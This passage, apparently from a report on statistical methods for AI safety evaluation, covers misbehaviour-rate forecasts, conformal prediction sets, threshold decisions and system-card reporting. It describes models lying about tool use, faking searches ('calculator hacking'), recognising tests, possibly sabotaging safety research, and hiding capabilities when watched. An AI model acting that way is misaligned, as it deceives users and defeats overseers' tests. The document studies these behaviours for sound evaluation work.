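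Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 out of 13, so the result is encouraging but comes from very few comparisons. The two methods disagreed in five cases, all of which favoured the simulation. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, a split that uneven would occur 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content, on which the existing test gave every model a perfect score and so could not predict any change.

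The main preregistered test, whose rules the researchers had published in advance, used GPT-5.4. It asked whether the simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast, that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model. It did not (p = 0.66). The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. These five categories show why (rates per 100,000 responses):

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
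|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but its large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that success. Many other rates barely changed, so a prediction of no change was hard to improve on. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that prediction in 8 of 11 categories.

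In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also compared two simulations of GPT-5.4 that differed only in which model's conversations they started from, and the largest gap was about 2.5-fold. So in this study, the shift in what users asked mattered less than how realistic the test was.

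The team registered a first set of forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4, then improved its simulation and registered new forecasts afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the baselines. Both corrections made the simulation look worse relative to the baselines, and the paper reports the corrected results.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the forecasts still correctly picked which of two models behaved better 64% of the time.

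The simulation measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, which is useful for planning how much monitoring a release needs. It gives little information about a rare catastrophe. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has a 90% chance of missing it.

### Calibrating a set on a few releases

Of the sixty past errors available for a conformal set, 20 are for GPT-5.4. Measured as ratios, the largest of these is a factor of 21 and the second largest, for extremism, is 3.5. If these 20 errors were exchangeable with the next one, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would have a 90% set from about 3 to 35 and a 95% set from about 0.5 to 210. The width of the 95% set, and so its usefulness, depends entirely on the single largest error.

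Those sets would be valid only for another kind of misbehaviour in the same release, but a developer wants a set for the next release. Errors within a release also tend to be correlated, because they share a simulation environment and a grader. Each release therefore counts as one trial, and there have been three releases.

With three past releases, conformal prediction can guarantee at most 75% coverage (3/4) for a fourth. The set would have to use the largest of all 60 errors, which is at least the factor of 21, but it would cover all 20 categories of the new release at once with 75% probability. Guaranteeing 90% would take 9 past releases, and 95% would take 19.

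The number of forecasts is growing, as OpenAI published estimates from production-like traffic again with GPT-5.5. Between August 2025 and March 2026 the company released a model in this series every two or three months. At that pace it would have nine forecasts about a year after GPT-5.5 and nineteen after about three years. But each improvement to the simulation makes the older errors less relevant, and Williams and colleagues have already fixed what they believe was the main cause of the 21-fold miss. The developer can get comparable errors by rerunning an improved simulation on old releases, provided nobody used the outcomes of those releases to tune the improvement.

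Until there have been enough releases, evaluators can honestly report only the list of past errors, with no coverage claim above 75%. The list is still useful because it shows that most forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two and that one was badly wrong.

### When the model recognises a test

Reweighting and worst-case bounds both assume that the model would respond to a given input in the same way whether it came from a test or from deployment. Evaluation awareness breaks that assumption, because a model that recognises tests may never behave in one as it would in deployment.

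Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Judging by its reasoning, it mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. By the lower-limit rule, the total variation distance between conventional test transcripts and real ones is at least 0.93, so a worst-case bound on the full transcripts would be useless. For simulated deployments, the rate of "test" labels was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

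AISI tried to build a more realistic test for a dangerous behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The setting was modelled on the coding assistant Claude Code, and another model played the user and supplied the results of every tool call.

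To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers took tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code and reran them in it. They showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and most did worse than guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, however, every model they tried could tell the test from real use.

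Souly and colleagues explain the difference by separating two sources of awareness. A model can detect that the environment is fake, for example because a tool returns an implausible result, and better engineering can fix that. It can also detect that the task is unusual. Few real users ask an assistant to alter another model's values, so such a request looks like a test even in a realistic environment. This second kind of awareness doesn't undermine the result if the same request would look as much like a test in deployment.

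The models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures count any mention of a test, even if the model went on to treat the situation as real. They can also be too low. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any model, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody will catch it.

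Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, give reasons to doubt that measuring awareness and correcting the score for it would work. They sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model.

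A model can become more careful both when it believes it is being graded and when it believes the stakes are real. Across their experiments, Nayan and colleagues found only weak relationships among how well a model detects tests, how much its behaviour changes and how easily researchers can alter that behaviour. Only one of 15 correlations was significant. An evaluator therefore cannot use an awareness rate to calculate how many points to add to the upper limit.

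### What testing from outside can never show

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes a general version of the problem, in which a model is unsafe only under some condition that is rare in tests and common in deployment, and the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. It proves that if the test is so small that it will probably miss the condition, no analysis of the results can reliably estimate the risk in deployment.

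The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically until the condition occurs. A test in which the condition never occurs gives the same results for both, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. The condition need not involve deception; in one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car has hardly been tested in snow, and its owner lives where it snows all winter.

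If the condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 test inputs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance that at least one contains it. Choosing each input based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case, where the answers give no hint of the condition. Access to the model's internals might help if the evaluator can reliably detect the condition there and has some deployment inputs to check for it.

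This describes the worst case and is not evidence that current models contain such conditions. It does show that outputs alone cannot provide a guarantee that holds for every possible model. In practice, an evaluator has to argue that the tested model is unlikely to be one of the bad cases.

### Better elicitation and later tools

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set lower limits on capability but not upper ones. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of programming error) in a benchmark. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several.

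A confidence range around the original 5% would have been correct for the original set-up, but no reasonable allowance for shift would have extended it to 71%. Developers sometimes describe a test score as if it were a limit on what the model can do. For example, OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it gives only the highest score among the settings tried.

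A developer can measure how much elicitation has improved in the past by retesting older models with today's tools and recording how far each score rises above the score at release. With 19 such gains, the largest would be a 95% upper limit for the next model's gain, if the gains are exchangeable. They probably aren't when tools improve at an uneven pace, but making an allowance based on past gains is still better than making none.

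New tools can also create kinds of input that no earlier test contained. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover sudden changes in what a model has access to. They did make progress on simulating existing tools. In an experiment on coding work inside OpenAI, a language model compared two work sessions, one with real tool results and one with simulated ones, and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. A developer can use such a simulation to test a new model on realistic work without letting it touch live systems, but still needs a new test if the release version gets additional tools.

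### Attackers who choose their inputs

An attacker can choose which tasks to attempt instead of drawing them at random. In the constructed example, the model solved 3 of 20 tasks. Someone who knows which kinds of task it can solve will attempt only those, and may succeed every time. In terms of the ratio bound, an attacker who attempts only that 15% of the pool makes those tasks about 6.7 times as common as in the test, and 6.7 × 15% is about 100%.

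When attackers search for a model's weaknesses, the deployment distribution depends on those weaknesses, so no fixed weighting of the test tasks can describe it. The useful quantity is the success rate of a capable attacker who is free to search, which a red-team campaign estimates more directly than a task pool does. Barnett and Thiergart argue that relying on such a campaign requires evaluators who are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They consider this plausible when the attackers are amateurs and doubtful when they are states.

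Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model specifically for the dangerous task. This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then do the same. A misuse test that relies on this advantage therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure.

### Testing a reference model

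A failed red-team campaign is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the same procedure succeeds more often against a reference model known to have it. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them.

Suppose the team runs ten independent campaigns against the reference model and all ten succeed. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is then 74%. If the new model were as capable and as easy to elicit as the reference, a single campaign against it would fail at most 26% of the time, and three independent campaigns would all fail at most 1.7% of the time. If the team had run only three campaigns against the reference and all three had succeeded, the lower limit would be 37%, and three failures against the new model would not be surprising.

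The strength of the evidence also depends on how often the procedure "succeeds" against a model everyone accepts as safe. If that happens 10% of the time, and we use the lower limit of 74% for the success rate against dangerous models, one failed campaign against the new model divides the odds that it is dangerous by about 3.5. If the success rate against dangerous models were known to be 90%, the factor would be 9. More runs against the reference model narrow that gap and require no additional access to the new model.

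Testing a reference model is an especially good way to expose weak elicitation. An evaluator who got 5% with GPT-4 Turbo and knew of the 71% result would conclude that the tools caused the low score. The check takes little effort for a task pool, since an older model with strong published results can serve as the reference.

The comparison becomes less reliable the less the new model resembles the reference model. Kaur warns that if the new model behaves differently when it suspects a test and the reference model does not, the success rate on the reference model is too optimistic. A developer could make the check stricter by training the reference model to hide its capability whenever it recognises a test, then counting how often the evaluators still find it. A high count would support a negative result for a new model that hides its abilities in a similar way, but not for one that hides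 them differently.

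## Choosing an action when the result is a set

An official who reads that a model's success rate is at most 34.4%, at 95% confidence, still has to decide whether to require stronger safeguards. The result settles this only if every success rate in the reported range is on the same side of the capability threshold. Otherwise the decision depends on who has the burden of proof and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

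### Below, above or across the threshold

A range can lie in three places:

- If it is entirely below the threshold, the test supports release without the extra safeguards.
- If it is entirely above the threshold, the policy requires the safeguards.
- If it contains the threshold, the test has not settled the matter.

In the constructed example, the threshold is 25% and the test has 20 tasks. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 21.6% if the model solves one task, 28.3% if it solves two and 34.4% if it solves three, so the whole range is below the threshold only if the model solves at most one. The lower limit first exceeds 25% at nine solved tasks, where it is 25.9%. Any score from two to eight is therefore inconclusive, including the model's actual score of three. If the evaluator has widened the limits to allow for differences between test and deployment, the official should use the widened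 limits.

The range between two one-sided 95% limits has only 90% coverage, but the verdict is still wrong at most 5% of the time because each model is exposed to only one of the two possible errors. A model at or above 25% can be wrongly called "below" but not wrongly called "above", and the reverse is true for a model under 25%.

The rule also works for sets of risk levels. If a policy requires stronger safeguards at High or above, {Low, Moderate} is below the threshold, {High, Critical} is at or above it, and {Moderate, High} spans it.

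### Who has to prove what

When a result is inconclusive, the default is to require safeguards if the developer must prove that the model is below the threshold, and to allow release without them if the regulator must prove that it is above. The table gives the chance of release without safeguards after a test on 20 tasks under each of these defaults, and under the common practice of comparing the point estimate with the threshold.

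| True success rate | Developer must prove "below" | Point estimate decides | Regulator must prove "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15% | 18% | 83% | over 99% |
| 25% | 2% | 41% | 96% |
| 40% | under 1% | 5% | 60% |
| 60% | under 1% | under 1% | 6% |

The policy is meant to catch the models in the last three rows. Placing the burden on the regulator misses most models with a true rate of 40%. Placing it on the developer catches nearly all of them but also imposes safeguards on most models with a true rate of 15%. Acting on the point estimate releases a model exactly on the threshold 41% of the time, so it is a less fair compromise than it appears.

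A developer that has the burden of proof has a reason to test more. A model with a true rate of 15% is about four times as likely to pass with 100 tasks as with 20. If the regulator has the burden, the developer gains from testing less. A model with a true rate of 40% avoids safeguards 60% of the time with 20 tasks, but about 6% with 100. With two tasks it always avoids them, because even two successes give a lower limit of only 22.4%. A regulator that accepts the burden therefore has to set a minimum number of tasks or run the test itself.

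Putting the burden on the developer weakens its motive to elicit the model's full ability, because it gains from a low score. The developer could also repeat the test with fresh tasks until the model passes. A model with a true rate of 25% has a 2.4% chance of passing one test but a 12% chance of passing at least one of five. The policy should therefore count every test and allow a developer to add tasks after an inconclusive result only under a sequential method chosen in advance.

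A developer that expects to fail to prove safeguards unnecessary can also apply them without attempting the proof. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and gives examples of this. Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biological risk while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence". This is a cautious response to an inconclusive result, but it gives the developer less reason to pay for a better measurement.

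For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that reverses the burden of proof. Stronger safeguards would apply once the exact lower confidence limit on a model's rate of completing *The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, exceeds zero. The number of attempts and the computing budget would be fixed in advance. They use a confidence limit so that the decision does not depend on a single noisy result, but one lucky run is still enough to trigger the safeguards. A model with a true rate of zero could never succeed, so *any* success puts the exact lower limit above zero.

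The number of attempts matters much more for this trigger. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 60% of tests with ten attempts and in 86% of tests with three. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one completion.

### The best worst case

Many decisions involve more than two options. Suppose a developer can release a model normally, release it with stronger safeguards, or hold it back, and that its dangerous capability may be below, near or above the threshold. The payoffs are in arbitrary units:

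| Action | Below | Near | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard release | 10 | 2 | −100 |
| Release with stronger safeguards | 7 | 6 | −20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the developer finds each action's lowest payoff among the levels in the prediction set, then picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. For the set {below, near}, the lowest payoffs are 2 for standard release, 6 for stronger safeguards and 0 for holding, so the developer adds safeguards. The developer would choose standard release if the set were {below}, and holding if it contained all three levels.

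Someone who maximises expected utility would use probabilities instead. If these are 0.90 for below, 0.08 for near and 0.02 for above, the average payoff is

- 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.16 for standard release
- 0.90 × 7 + 0.08 × 6 − 0.02 × 20 = 6.38 for stronger safeguards

and standard release wins. The two rules disagree because they pursue different goals. Standard release has the higher average, while stronger safeguards pay at least 6 with 98% probability. The disagreement is also narrow here. Moving one percentage point from "below" to "above" would make stronger safeguards the better choice on average too.

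*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that prediction sets are enough for an agent who wants such a floor. The agent chooses an action and a floor for each case. The payoff must reach the floor with probability at least 1 − α, and the agent wants the average floor to be as high as possible. An agent who knows all the probabilities can do no better than one who sees only a well-designed prediction set and applies the worst-case rule.

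Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof for a single case:

1. Any set with 95% coverage gives a valid floor. Whenever the true level is in the set, the chosen action pays at least its lowest payoff within the set, and this happens at least 95% of the time.
2. The best possible floor can be reached in this way. Take the action with the highest 95% floor and form the set of all levels at which it pays at least that much. By the definition of the floor, this set has at least 95% coverage, and the worst-case rule applied to it does at least as well.

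The set has to be designed around the payoffs. Suppose the probabilities were 3% for below, 93% for near and 4% for above. A common method adds levels from most to least probable until their total reaches at least 95%, which gives {near, above}. The worst-case rule then leads to holding the model, for a payoff of 0. But {below, near} also has enough coverage, at 96%, and the same rule then leads to stronger safeguards, with a worst-case payoff of 6 within the set.

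Kiyani and colleagues provide an algorithm, Risk Averse Calibration, that builds sets from the payoffs, a predictor's probabilities and past cases. The sets have guaranteed coverage if the past and new cases are exchangeable, even if the predictor is poor. But with fewer than 19 past models, the only valid 95% set still contains all three levels, so the developer would have to hold every model.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all decisions. Holding has a value of 0 at every level, so it can never fall below its guaranteed minimum. If a developer holds half of its models, all the misses occur in the other half, where the miss rate can reach 10%. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) extend the method to give a separate guarantee for each action, which would suit an official who cares mainly about released models.

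### What the worst-case rule ignores

A prediction set discards the probabilities of the levels in it. Probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% give the same set, {below, near}, as probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, although maximising expected utility would mean standard release in the first case and stronger safeguards in the second. The case for sets is that probabilities are only as good as the forecaster. Good calibration, where events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, is not enough, because, as Simeone points out, a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always quotes the base rates is perfectly calibrated. Checking a stated probability of 2% would also take hundreds of past cases, which developers don't have. An official can reasonably ask for both the set and the probabilities, and treat only the set as guaranteed.

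The worst-case rule can also undervalue further testing. Suppose a trial reveals the model's true level but lowers the payoff by 1. The developer's payoff would then be 9, 5 or −1, with an average of 8.48, which is higher than for any other option. But the worst case in {below, near} is 5, compared with 6 for releasing with safeguards immediately, so a developer following the rule would skip the trial. The same is true for the other two sets. A policy that uses the worst-case rule therefore needs a separate rule for ordering more tests, for instance whenever the set crosses the threshold.

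A more serious objection is that most of the harm may come from the 5% of cases in which the true level is outside the set. If releasing a model above the threshold with safeguards had a payoff of −10,000 instead of −20, the rule would still choose release with safeguards for {below, near}, because "above" is not in the set. The average payoff would be about −193. Raising the coverage to 99% would bring "above" into the set and lead to holding, but a 99% set needs at least 99 past cases, and a 99.9% set needs at least 999. A more practical remedy is to keep the most severe level in the set unless there is specific evidence against it, though this would lead to more unnecessary safeguards.

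Coverage also doesn't measure the size of a miss, which is why conformal risk control weights misses by severity. This matters less for an exact upper limit on a success rate, because large misses are much rarer than small ones. A rule that passes models with at most one success in 20 tasks will pass a model with a true success rate of 25% in 2.4% of tests, one with a rate of 30% in 0.8%, and one with a rate of 40% in 0.05%.

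### How people decide with prediction sets

Officials seldom work from a payoff table, so the effect of sets on human judgement matters too. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this effect in a randomised trial with 450 people (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). The trial used three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, judging the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. Some participants worked alone, some always saw an AI model's three likeliest answers, and some saw a conformal set with the same coverage as the three answers. Conformal sets contain fewer answers when the model is more certain.

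Participants with conformal sets were the most accurate on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. People did best when the set contained a single answer. In a repeat of the emotion task with sets averaging 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

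Participants also trusted the sets about as much as they should have, picking an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, close to the coverage they were told. But they saw the correct answer after every question and could learn how reliable the sets were, whereas an official may wait years to find out whether a model was dangerous. On two of the three tasks, the AI model's top answer was more accurate than people with sets. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time.

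Larger sets seem to help people less. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared 95% conformal sets with displays of a model's top answer or top ten answers. The sets were no better, and sometimes worse, on ordinary images. They gave a slight advantage on images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. Jessica Hullman, whose laboratory ran the experiment, reports that sets for the hard images in this second group averaged about 61 labels. An official who receives three risk levels out of four has a similar problem, because the set rules out only one level.

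Whether people may choose an option outside the set is a separate decision. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found, in an experiment with 2,751 participants, that people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could overrule it. However, the restriction harms people who would have answered correctly on their own when the set omits the correct answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to cap the frequency of this harm, and finds that a tighter cap reduces accuracy. For dangerous capabilities, choosing a level below the set is riskier than choosing one above it, so a sensible compromise would let officials go above the set freely but require a written reason for going below it.

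*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) restricts which actions a person can choose, instead of which labels, and its human study suggests that people and AI may do better together than either does alone. A developer could similarly give an executive a short list of permitted release options.

Guaranteeing coverage separately for each group can make the sets' benefits more unequal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), sets improved human accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others, and equalising coverage across groups widened the difference. For some groups with low model accuracy, people did worse with the equalised sets than with no help. Calibrating an automated grader separately for chemistry, hacking and virology is still the right way to guarantee coverage in each. But if virology is harder to grade, its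 sets will be larger and may be of little help to reviewers.

An inconclusive result may also lead people to do too little. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians who worked alone, with all of an AI system's predictions, or with the potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm from overreliance on the AI but led clinicians to miss more cases that needed attention. An official might likewise take "no verdict" as reassurance, which is another reason to attach a default action to that result.

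None of these experiments involved a decision about releasing an AI model, and most used quick, low-stakes tasks. The results support small sets and clear defaults, but they don't show how well a regulator would use either.

### Choosing α from the costs of error

The usual α of 5% is a convention, and a different α can change the action. If the three levels have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the smallest set with 90% coverage is {below}, which leads to standard release. At 95% the set is {below, near}, which leads to stronger safeguards, and at 99% it contains all three levels, which leads to holding.

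Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from costs. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model is worthwhile if the odds after the test are at most 1/L. The test multiplies the odds by the ratio

(chance of this result if the model is dangerous) / (chance of this result if it is acceptable)

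so this ratio must be at most

τ = 1/(L × O₀)

If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds are even, the threshold τ is 0.01. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate. In that comparison, a clean result needs at least 915 prompts to meet the threshold when the higher rate is 1%, and at least 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

Applying the same rule to the constructed example shows what the 95% convention implies. Suppose a dangerous model has a true rate of 25%, an acceptable one has a true rate of 10%, and the model is equally likely to be either.

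| Successes in 20 tasks | Ratio | Highest L at which release is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 1.4 |

With 20 tasks, the 95% rule passes a model that has at most one success. This is the best policy only if releasing a dangerous model is between 4.3 and 13 times as bad as imposing unnecessary safeguards. An official who considers it 100 times as bad should not release the model after 20 tasks, even if it has no successes. With 50 tasks, that official could accept up to four successes, whereas the 95% rule would accept seven. A model with a true success rate of 25% gets four or fewer successes in 0.2% of 50-task tests, so a ratio of 100 implies an α of about 0.2%.

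The prior odds matter as much as the costs. If only one model in ten is dangerous, the odds are 1 to 9, and an L of 100 has the same effect as an L of about 11 at even odds. A developer and a regulator may disagree about both the odds and L, but the rule depends only on their product, which a policy could state in advance.

An α this small is achievable for a success rate, because running more tasks can provide the evidence. A prediction set with an α of 0.2% would need data from at least 499 past models.

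### Several capabilities at once

A developer may report ten capabilities, each with a 95% upper limit. All ten limits hold together only 50% of the time if the errors never coincide, and 60% of the time if they are independent. The Bonferroni correction restores 95% coverage for the whole list by allowing each limit an error rate of 0.5%. If a model fails all 20 tasks in an evaluation, the correction raises the upper limit from 13.9% to 23.3%. This is still below a 25% threshold, but one success would now raise the limit to 31.7%. With 16 capabilities, the limit would exceed the threshold even with no successes.

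Whether the correction is necessary depends on the claim. Suppose the only decision is whether to release the model without safeguards, and the policy allows this only if all ten upper limits are below their thresholds. If the model's true rate exceeds one threshold, it can pass that test only if the upper limit falls below the true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. No correction is needed, because requiring the model to pass the other nine tests can only make a wrongful release less likely. However, requiring a model to pass all ten tests can block acceptable models. A model with a true rate of 5% on every capability has a 74% chance of passing each 20-task test but only about a 5% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent.

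The correction does matter when the developer promises that the whole list is right and people rely on the statements separately, for instance when one agency uses the biology result and another uses the hacking result. It also matters when the regulator must prove that the model is over at least one threshold. A model just under all ten thresholds has a 4% chance of a false alarm on each test, but a 34% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten if the tests are independent.

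The evaluator does not have to divide the 5% equally. For a clean result on 500 tasks, cutting the allowed error from 5% to 0.5% raises the limit only from 0.6% to 1.1%. It therefore makes sense to give large tests a small share and leave more for the small ones, as long as the evaluator fixes the shares before testing.

### When the threshold is uncertain too

All these rules treat the threshold as known, but its value is often a rough judgement. Anterola and colleagues defend a threshold of zero for *The Last Ones* partly because any specific rate, such as 5%, would be easier to dispute. With ten attempts, the one-sided lower limit exceeds 5% only if the model completes the attack at least three times. GPT-5.5 completed it twice, so it would trigger safeguards with a threshold of zero but not with one of 5%. Mythos Preview completed it six times and would trigger them with either. In practice,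 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, while Mythos Preview triggered no formal protocol because Anthropic had no hacking threshold.

They also try to derive a limit from expected harm. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. For a publicly available model with Mythos Preview's abilities, they estimate $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. To stay under $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risk, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

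That 1.5% is very uncertain. It depends on the world's current losses from cybercrime, which Anterola and colleagues estimate at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that input alone across its interval moves the permitted exposure from 7.4% down to 0.7%. Many of the other inputs are their own assumptions, and California's figure refers to a single incident, not an annual total. They are confident only that public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole interval. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

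An official can also treat an uncertain threshold as a range. Suppose experts agree only that the right threshold for the constructed example is between 15% and 35%. A cautious rule would call a model "below" if its upper limit is under 15% and "above" if its lower limit is over 35%. With 20 tasks, a model would count as below only if it solved none of them. The 95% guarantee would still apply only to the model's success rate, because the experts' range has no guaranteed coverage.

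More testing may not resolve the uncertainty. If a model solves 400 of 2,000 tasks, the range for its success rate is roughly 18% to 22%, entirely inside the disputed zone. The official then knows the success rate quite precisely and needs better evidence about how much harm a model with that rate would cause.

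## Writing the result up

An official can tell whether a result lies below, above or across a threshold only if the report gives the counts, the method and the threshold. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often leave out at least one of these.

### What system cards report now

The level of detail can vary widely within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often GPT-5.6 Sol will break content rules in real use. For harassment, the forecast is 8.6 of every 100,000 responses. To find changes since GPT-5.5 that are unlikely to be noise, OpenAI used a two-sided Fisher exact test, a standard way to compare two rates, at the 10% level. OpenAI states that it did not correct for testing several categories at once. Readers therefore know that chance alone could flag up to one in ten unchanged categories, and can treat the two changes OpenAI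 found with some caution.

The same card gives scores on difficult prompts to three decimal places, without ranges or the number of prompts. On extremism, GPT-5.4 scored 1.000, GPT-5.5 scored 0.925, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 0.962, 0.981 and 0.981. The smallest test that could produce these scores has 53 prompts, with 49 safe answers for a score of 0.925, 51 for 0.962 and 52 for 0.981. If that is the real size, GPT-5.5 failed four prompts that GPT-5.4 passed. If two equally safe models differed on four prompts, one of them would pass all four one time in eight, so the drop from a perfect score is weak evidence of a decline. Reporting counts, such as "49 of 53", would have made this obvious.

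Developers often describe the results of dangerous capability evaluations in words. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and describes its rate of successful attacks as "much higher" than GPT-5.6 Sol's. With only 20 flaws, readers need the counts to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. If Astra had exploited five flaws that Sol could not, and Sol none that Astra could not, equally good models that differed on five flaws would still split that unevenly 6% of the time. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test, a result that can be reported without statistics.

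OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests under separate headings for the High threshold, the Critical threshold and general information, so readers can see which tests bear on which decision. Some of the newer tests have no threshold. In one, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, and Turner quotes OpenAI's statement that it has no "indicative threshold" yet for a worrying result. In another, two leading pandemic scientists tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual restrictions. Their published verdict is that the model "shows weakness" at this, but OpenAI withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful biological ideas. That is a good reason to withhold the ideas, but a developer could usually still publish how many separate attempts the experts made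 and how many succeeded.

Reporting a single risk level can also hide uncertainty. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical risk. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the model probably did not deserve a Critical rating in biology, but was not confident of this. A prediction set could express that uncertainty as {High, Critical}.

Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty more openly, but it also uses words rather than numbers. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. "Some uncertainty" could mean a 2% chance of being wrong or a 40% chance. In the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that it may discuss a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place, because the exact answer then matters less. This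 is reasonable for the release decision, but it gives outsiders less evidence for checking the next decision, which may rely on comparing the new model with the old one. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied partly on such a comparison, finding that the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests.

A report should state whether a result is inconclusive because of the sample size or because of what the test measures. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Collecting more data to narrow the interval around the score would not have resolved either problem.

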